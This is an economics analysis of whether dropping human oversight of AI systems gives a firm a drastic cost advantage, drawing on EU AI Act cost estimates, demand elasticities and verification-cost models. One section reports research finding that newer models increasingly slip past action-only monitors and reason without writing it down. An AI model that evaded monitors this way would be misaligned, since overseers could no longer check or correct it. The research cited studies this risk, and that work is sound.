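| Arranging software upgrades | 9 hours | €288 |
| Training staff | 8 hours | €256 |
| Buying additional software | – | €500 |
| Employing a data scientist | One-tenth of a full-time post | €6,400 a year |
| Total | | €7,764 |

The total is 4.6% of the system's development cost. Arrow's test depends on oversight's share of the cost of producing one more unit with the system, so this percentage cannot show whether removing oversight is drastic. Treating it as that share would imply that removal is drastic only at elasticities above about 22. The percentage also depends on the period covered. If the €6,400 recurs for five years and the other items do not, oversight costs €33,364, or about 20% of the development cost.

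The setup items, €1,364 in all, are fixed costs. The data scientist's pay recurs every year, but in the model it does not depend on use either. Renda and colleagues scale costs with the value of the system, so oversight of a system worth €340,000 costs €15,528 whether it handles a thousand cases a year or a million. If the model is taken literally, none of the €7,764 belongs in unit cost, so removing it would not affect the monopoly price.

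In practice, the cost of oversight often grows with use. The official figure of €6,400 a year pays for 200 hours of a data scientist's time at €32 an hour. For a lender whose AI system decides 10,000 loan applications a year, that is 1.2 minutes per application. Spending five minutes on each would cost about €26,700 a year, four times the official figure, and about €267,000 if there were 100,000 applications. Blake likewise writes that the labour cost of human review rises roughly in line with the number of transactions.

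Renda and colleagues knew that one figure had to cover very different arrangements. In one of their examples, a refusal of social security benefits takes effect only after a person has approved it, which requires staff time for every refusal. In another, an AI system rejects credit card applications by itself, and a person reviews a rejection afterwards. A driverless car could have a stop button, or its designers could program it to stop when visibility is poor, which takes no reviewer's time. Renda and colleagues say that because of this uncertainty, the oversight requirement does not fit easily into their standard cost tables. They say it is unknown how many existing systems lack adequate oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful and whether firms would have to redesign their systems.

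Having an outside body certify the system would add another fixed cost. Renda and colleagues list €1,600 for the assessor's work on human oversight, but the six hours they allow at €400 an hour come to €2,400, the amount also needed to reach their overall total. Preparing the documents would cost the firm another €960.

### Criticism of the estimate

Much of the public dispute concerned costs other than oversight. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a competing, higher estimate by Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation. Mueller included the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures a firm uses to show that it meets the rules, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be misleading. This cost matters a great deal to a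 small company deciding whether to enter the market, but it is mainly fixed, so Arrow's threshold is the same whichever side is right.

Critics also questioned how many systems the Act would cover. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that the Act's definition was too broad for that assumption, and asked for a substitute assessment. A higher percentage would raise the total cost to the economy without changing the cost of overseeing any one system.

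The estimate for oversight depends directly on the assumed wage of €32 an hour. At a workshop that Renda and colleagues held to check their figures, most of the experts thought this wage was too low for people with AI skills. Doubling it would raise the estimate to about €15,000.

Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) also points out that the model assumes no distinction between firms that supply AI systems and firms that use them. The distinction matters for human oversight because a supplier designs the stop button once, while a user pays somebody to watch the system for as long as it runs. Combining the two hides the part of the cost most likely to grow with output.

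The estimate may also be too low if regulators require oversight that works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with the people who oversee each system, which take far more resources. A firm could satisfy a checklist with a quick sign-off that costs $4 at the GDPval wage, but it might need something closer to the $132 review to pass an experiment.

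In one respect, the official method understates what a firm would save by removing oversight. Renda and colleagues reduce their totals to account for what firms already do voluntarily. That is correct for measuring the burden of a new law, but a firm that drops oversight saves its whole cost, including what it would have spent voluntarily. The figure before the reduction is therefore the right one for Arrow's test.

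### What the law requires, and when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Another article requires firms that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

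Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output, though two people must confirm certain biometric matches. It is uncertain how much a firm must do beyond making intervention possible. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, notes that the Act clearly calls for human oversight in its aims but is less clear about the specific duties of those who use AI systems.

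These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

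Once the duties apply, the most a firm can lawfully save is the difference between what its rivals spend on oversight and the legal minimum. For example, if a credit decision costs rivals €20, including €10 for human review, and the law requires only €2 of review, a new competitor can save at most €8, or 40%. That saving is drastic only if the elasticity of market demand exceeds 2.5. Without the law, the competitor could save up to 50%, which would be drastic at an elasticity above 2. If the law required the full €10 of review, the competitor could not lawfully save anything by removing oversight, so the removal would not be drastic at any elasticity.

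Because of the postponement, a lender that stopped reviewing credit decisions in December 2026 would have about a year before the Act required it to make human intervention possible again. EU data protection law may prevent even this, since it already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. The year's savings would also have to cover the cost of dismissing reviewers and then hiring and training new ones.

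## Models of the oversight share as AI gets cheaper

As AI gets cheaper, human oversight becomes a larger share of unit cost in purely digital work, but this does not always make removing oversight more likely to be a drastic innovation. With linear demand, cheaper AI makes Arrow's condition harder to meet. Oversight may also get cheaper along with the work, through sampling or AI reviewers, and then its share may not rise.

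### How the share changes

Suppose an AI system prepares a report for $80 and a person checks it for $20, so oversight is 20% of the unit cost. If the AI's cost falls to $20 and the check still costs $20, oversight's share rises to 50%. If the AI's cost falls to $5, the share is 80%, and it approaches 100% as the AI's cost approaches zero. In the GDPval calculation, the share was already near 100% when nobody redid failed work, because GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task.

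Physical costs keep oversight's share of total cost lower. In the $20 Waymo ride with 88 cents of remote assistance, all other costs would have to fall from about $19 to $3.50 before oversight reached 20%. Cheaper computing alone cannot cut them that far, because the company still has to buy, charge and clean the cars. In the street shop with an AI manager, making the AI model free would raise the supervisor's share of unit cost by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if robots replaced the shop staff at no cost, the supervisor's share would be about 6%.

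Oversight's share of unit cost rises only while r falls faster than h. If r halves every year and h falls by 20% a year, the share for the $100 report rises from 20% to 51% in three years. If both halve every year, it stays at 20%.

### Two demand curves as costs fall

If dropping oversight causes no added losses, it saves h per unit. To be a drastic innovation, it must save at least c/ε dollars per unit, which equals current sales divided by the number of extra sales that a $1 price cut would bring. In the tax-return market, that was 1,000 divided by 200, or $5.

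When AI lowers r for every firm, competition lowers the price and sales grow. The required saving can then rise or fall, depending on how many more sales each further dollar off the price brings in. Suppose two markets each sell 1,000 reports at a price of $100. In the first, demand is linear and reaches zero at $110, so every dollar off the price adds 100 sales. When the price falls to $50, sales grow to 6,000 and the required saving rises from $10 to $60. In the second, the elasticity is 3 at every price. When the price falls to $50, sales grow to 8,000 and another dollar off adds about 480, so the required saving falls from $33 to $17.

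With constant elasticity above one, the condition h > (h + r)/ε becomes

r < (ε − 1)h,

which is easier to meet as r falls. With linear demand, the saving must exceed a − c, where a is the price at which sales stop. Since c is h + r, the condition is

2h + r > a,

which is harder to meet as r falls. The table applies both conditions to the same two markets, with oversight fixed at $20 per report.

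| Other unit cost (r) | Rivals' unit cost (c) | Oversight share | Monopoly price without oversight, linear demand | Monopoly price without oversight, elasticity of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $100 | 20% | $95 (drastic) | $120 |
| $60 | $80 | 25% | $85 | $90 |
| $40 | $60 | 33% | $75 | $60 (at the threshold) |
| $20 | $40 | 50% | $65 | $30 (drastic) |
| $5 | $25 | 80% | $57.50 | $7.50 (drastic) |

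In the linear market, removing oversight is drastic only while r is above $70. The elasticity of demand at rivals' unit cost is 10 in the top row and below one by the time oversight makes up half of that cost. If r fell to zero, oversight would be rivals' entire unit cost. A firm without oversight would then want to charge $55, but rivals' cost of $20 would still limit its price.

In an intermediate case, each dollar off the price raises sales by the same percentage. The required saving is then the same at every price (about $20 if the percentage is 5%), so only the size of h matters, not changes in r.

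No real market is likely to follow either curve all the way down. An elasticity of 3 means that sales grow eightfold each time the price halves, which is impossible for annual tax returns, since each household files only one. Sales could keep growing at that rate for longer in software or data analysis, where people might find uses for cheap work that nobody would have paid for before. An elasticity measured at today's price is therefore a poor guide to whether cheaper AI will help or hinder a drastic innovation, which depends on whether new uses keep appearing as the price falls.

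### Why human checking may stay expensive

Catalini and colleagues give a detailed reason to expect r to fall faster than h. In the simplest version of their model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the stock of computing power, so doubling computing power halves the cost. The cost of verifying the result is

reviewer's wage × feedback time / reviewer's experience.

Feedback time is how long the truth about a result takes to emerge. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to run, but can be years for an investment. An experienced reviewer can often judge the result sooner. The formula does not include computing power.

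In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, firms automate a task when that costs less than human work, and they verify the result only when verification costs less than the most they would pay for safety. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. These tasks form the "runaway risk zone", where firms do better to release the work unchecked.

Checking may even become more expensive as AI takes over the routine tasks that juniors used to learn from. In the model, halving that practice eventually halves reviewers' experience, which doubles the cost of checking if wages and feedback times stay the same. If experience fades by 10% a year, the cost is about 25% higher after five years. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The fall is evidence of less training, but not that checking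 has become more expensive.

The model's most pessimistic result depends on the strong assumption that unverified work adds nothing to useful output. But much unreviewed work is correct, as the records of the customer-support software company suggest. The cost of verification can also be high even when a check takes little paid time, because it includes the risk of being responsible for a result until it is known whether the result is correct.

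Dropping a check can be profitable at values of L too high for it to be drastic, but cheaper AI narrows that range if demand has a constant elasticity above one. When r is close to zero and the elasticity is 3, a firm with a $20 check gains from dropping it if L is below $20, and the change is drastic only if L is below about $13.30. With the linear demand curve above, dropping the same check could not be drastic at any value of L.

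The model also gives every firm the same verification budget, so rivals with the same costs and risks would all stop checking at about the same time. A firm could gain an advantage if liability rules made its rivals keep checking but did not apply to it.

### Cheaper forms of checking

Better tools and training could slow or reverse the rise in checking costs. Catalini and colleagues suggest software that condenses an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, and simulations in which juniors practise on rare cases. Firms can also spend less human time on each output. The next table uses the earlier example of a report with $20 of other costs and a $20 review.

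| Form of checking | Human cost per report | Oversight share | Elasticity needed to remove the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every report and approves steps along the way | $20.00 | 50% | Above 2 |
| A person reviews only the finished report | $6.67 | 25% | Above 4 |
| A person fully reviews one report in ten | $2.00 | 9% | Above 11 |
| An AI system reviews every report and a person fully reviews the 5% it flags | $1.00 | 5% | Above 21 |

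The second row assumes that an agent used to ask for ten one-minute approvals before a five-minute final review. Dropping the approvals removes two-thirds of the human time. The method suits work that stays private until it is finished. If the agent can send payments or delete files along the way, a final review may come too late.

A firm can estimate how often its system fails by checking a sample of the output, but this does not stop most failures. A firm that produces 10,000 reports a month and samples 1,000 of them will find about ten defects if 1% of reports are defective. If the defect rate doubles, the firm will find about 20, a noticeable change. But nine-tenths of the defective reports still reach customers, so sampling is a poor substitute for reviewing every report when one mistake can be ruinous.

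The AI reviewer in the last row costs 50 cents per report, which counts toward r because no person is involved. Switching from full review to this arrangement cuts unit cost by 46%, from $40 to $21.50. If the switch added no losses, the first firm to make it would have a drastic innovation in a market with an elasticity of 3. Once its rivals had switched too, dropping the last dollar of human review would save less than 5%, so most of the possible saving comes before oversight ends, as with robotaxis.

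### Why AI reviewers are not yet a full substitute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The monitor can block an action or call for human review. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

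Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they more often get past monitors that see only their actions, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

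OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Both indirect measures suggest that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models improve.

These findings matter most for agents that could do harm while they work. An AI reviewer of tax returns mainly looks for ordinary mistakes that are visible in the return, and the larger problem there is that it may share the blind spots of the system that prepared the return. Suppose 5 returns in 100 contain an error and the reviewer would catch 80% of unrelated errors, leaving one. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the reviewer misses all of those and 20% of the rest, so three errors remain. At $100 per error, the expected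 loss is $3 per return instead of $1.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, points out that this problem could extend across an economy. If many firms use copies of the same agent, their mistakes may occur together instead of averaging out.

A person can add value even when an AI reviews well, but perhaps should not check last. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each reviewer may correct an error or introduce a new one. The reviewer with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second should go last. For example, if a person corrects 60% of wrong answers but spoils 3% of right ones, and an AI reviewer corrects 50% and spoils 1%, their ratios are 20 and 50, so the AI reviewer should go last.

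If 10% of the original answers are wrong, 4.3% of all answers are still wrong after the person and then the AI reviewer check them, compared with 5.9% after the AI reviewer alone. Removing the person adds about 1.6 errors per hundred answers, so if each error costs $100, the human check is worth keeping only if it costs less than about $1.60 per answer. This assumes that the person and the AI reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If the AI reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as the first system, the person would be worth more.

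### The effect of wages

In the example with a $20 review and $20 of other costs, raising reviewers' pay by 50% would increase the oversight share from 50% to 60%, while halving it would lower the share to 33%. With an elasticity of 3, removing oversight would be drastic at the higher wage and exactly at the threshold at the lower one. In the linear market, pay would have to rise to more than 2.25 times its original level for removal to be drastic.

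Catalini and colleagues expect skilled reviewers to become scarce, which could raise their pay by more than their speed offsets. If an expert takes half as long as a less skilled reviewer but earns two and a half times as much per hour, each check by the expert costs 25% more.

Other models allow AI to push wages down. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 when AI that matches the average person arrives, on a scale where running one AI copy costs 1. Pay for coordinators, who are weak at the work itself but help others work together, falls from 2.41 to 1.30, though everyone keeps a job. When AI becomes better than every specialist but still coordinates poorly, coordinators earn more than specialists, 0.48 against 0.39, although both earn much less than before.

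Whether the oversight share h rises or falls therefore depends on whether AI can replace reviewers' skill. The model's coordinators are only a rough proxy for reviewers, because the model doesn't include mistakes for them to catch.

### When firms without people win

Imas and colleagues mainly study when AI-only firms can produce more cheaply than firms that employ people. A firm's output per worker depends on its competence at the tasks and on how well its members coordinate. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel the benefits of dividing the work.

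A team of people can outperform an AI system that is better than any of them alone. In one example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The weaker skill limits the result, so each has a competence of only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5, which is higher than that of a team of copies of an AI system that scores 3 for each skill.

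A balanced team of six makes 13.8 units of output per person. If a person could earn 1 elsewhere and an AI copy also costs 1, AI-only firms become cheaper once each copy makes more than 13.8 units. When the AI system scores 4 on both skills and its coordination gradually improves, human-only firms suddenly disappear and specialists' employment drops from twelve to zero. In a second example, people and AI copies already work in the same firm, and the number of specialists falls gradually from 4.58 to zero as the AI's task skills improve.

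Lower wages would delay the change. If people would work for a quarter of what an AI copy costs, each copy would have to make about 55 units before AI-only production was cheaper than the balanced team.

If AI copies coordinate well enough, they become more productive as their firm grows, without limit. One giant firm then supplies a large market. In a small market, demand runs out before the firm can grow that large, so human or mixed firms may survive.

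These results concern people who do the work, so they provide little direct evidence about removing reviewers. They also depend on the assumption that firms break even, so even a giant firm can't earn the monopoly profit in Arrow's model.

The example's demand curve also makes a drastic innovation less likely as AI improves. It is linear and reaches zero demand at a price of 0.3, so the elasticity is below one at any price below 0.15. When AI copies make 13.8 units each, a unit costs about 0.07, and the elasticity at that price is about 0.3. If unit cost did not depend on firm size, no further saving could then be drastic. A larger market would not change this, because in this model it multiplies sales by the same factor at every price, which leaves the elasticity the same.

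### When keeping people pays

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, make the choice depend on the size of the market as well as on wages. A firm can keep a full team to work with AI or automate and dismiss part of it. The team's pay does not vary with the number of customers, while the automated firm buys AI by usage. Keeping people gains the firm

κM − dℓw,

where M is the size of the market and κ is how much more the firm earns per dollar of market size with a full team. The second term is the pay saved by automating: the share of the team dismissed (d), times the size of the team (ℓ), times the wage (w).

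For example, a firm might spend $100,000 a month on its full team and be able to save $80,000 by automating. If κ is 20 cents, it should keep the team when the market size M is above $400,000. At $420,000, the team brings in an extra $84,000, which is more than automating would save. If M stayed the same, a wage rise of more than 5% would make automating the better choice.

M also depends on what other firms do, because workers spend part of their pay locally. Suppose M is $370,000 plus half of the average firm's payroll. If every firm keeps its team, M is $420,000 and each firm does better by keeping it. If every firm automates, average payroll falls to $20,000 and M to $380,000. A full team would then bring in only $76,000 more, so no firm wants to rebuild one. Either outcome can persist, and a firm may dismiss people only because it expects others to do so.

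Flexible wages work against this. In the example, rebuilding a team would be profitable again if local wages fell by more than about 5% when every firm automated. Banerjee and Wang show that two stable outcomes can still exist with flexible wages, but only if the loss of local spending outweighs the benefit of cheaper labour.

The result depends most on the assumption that κ is positive. Banerjee and Wang justify this by arguing that people add value through customisation, verification and accountability. Better unattended AI would reduce that value. If κ fell from 20 cents to 19, the team would bring in only $79,800 even in the larger market, and every firm would automate.

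The automation they describe is not drastic in Arrow's sense, because the team's pay is a fixed cost, as code review is at most software companies. A reviewer whose hours rise with output would be a variable cost, which would have to go into a different part of the model.

### Firm size and market power

Cheaper AI could also make the assumption that unit cost is the same at every level of output false. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may generate training data as they work, which improves the agents and lowers costs. A firm can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. If the improvements do not have diminishing returns, the firm with the most output has the lowest costs, and production tends to concentrate in a few firms.

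Data from sales could turn a moderate saving into a drastic one. In the earlier market, where rivals' unit cost was 100 and sales stopped at a price of 150, a firm that saved 30 per unit won every sale under price competition, but its saving fell short of the 50 needed to be drastic. If the data from those sales lowered its unit cost by another 25, its total saving would be 55 and its monopoly price would be 97.5, which is below its rivals' cost. Rivals with no sales would have no new data to help them catch up.

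Hadfield and Koh caution that large firms need not have market power. They cite a model in which lower coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. Such a firm could be very large and still face several equally large competitors in each market, which would keep its prices close to cost.

Dropping oversight too early could also interrupt the supply of training data. Catalini and colleagues describe how reviewers' corrections and approvals become training material that makes the reviewers' work easier to automate. A firm without reviewers has to rely more on customer complaints, which arrive later and miss errors that customers do not notice. A rival that kept its reviewers longer might therefore be the first with a system that could safely do without them.
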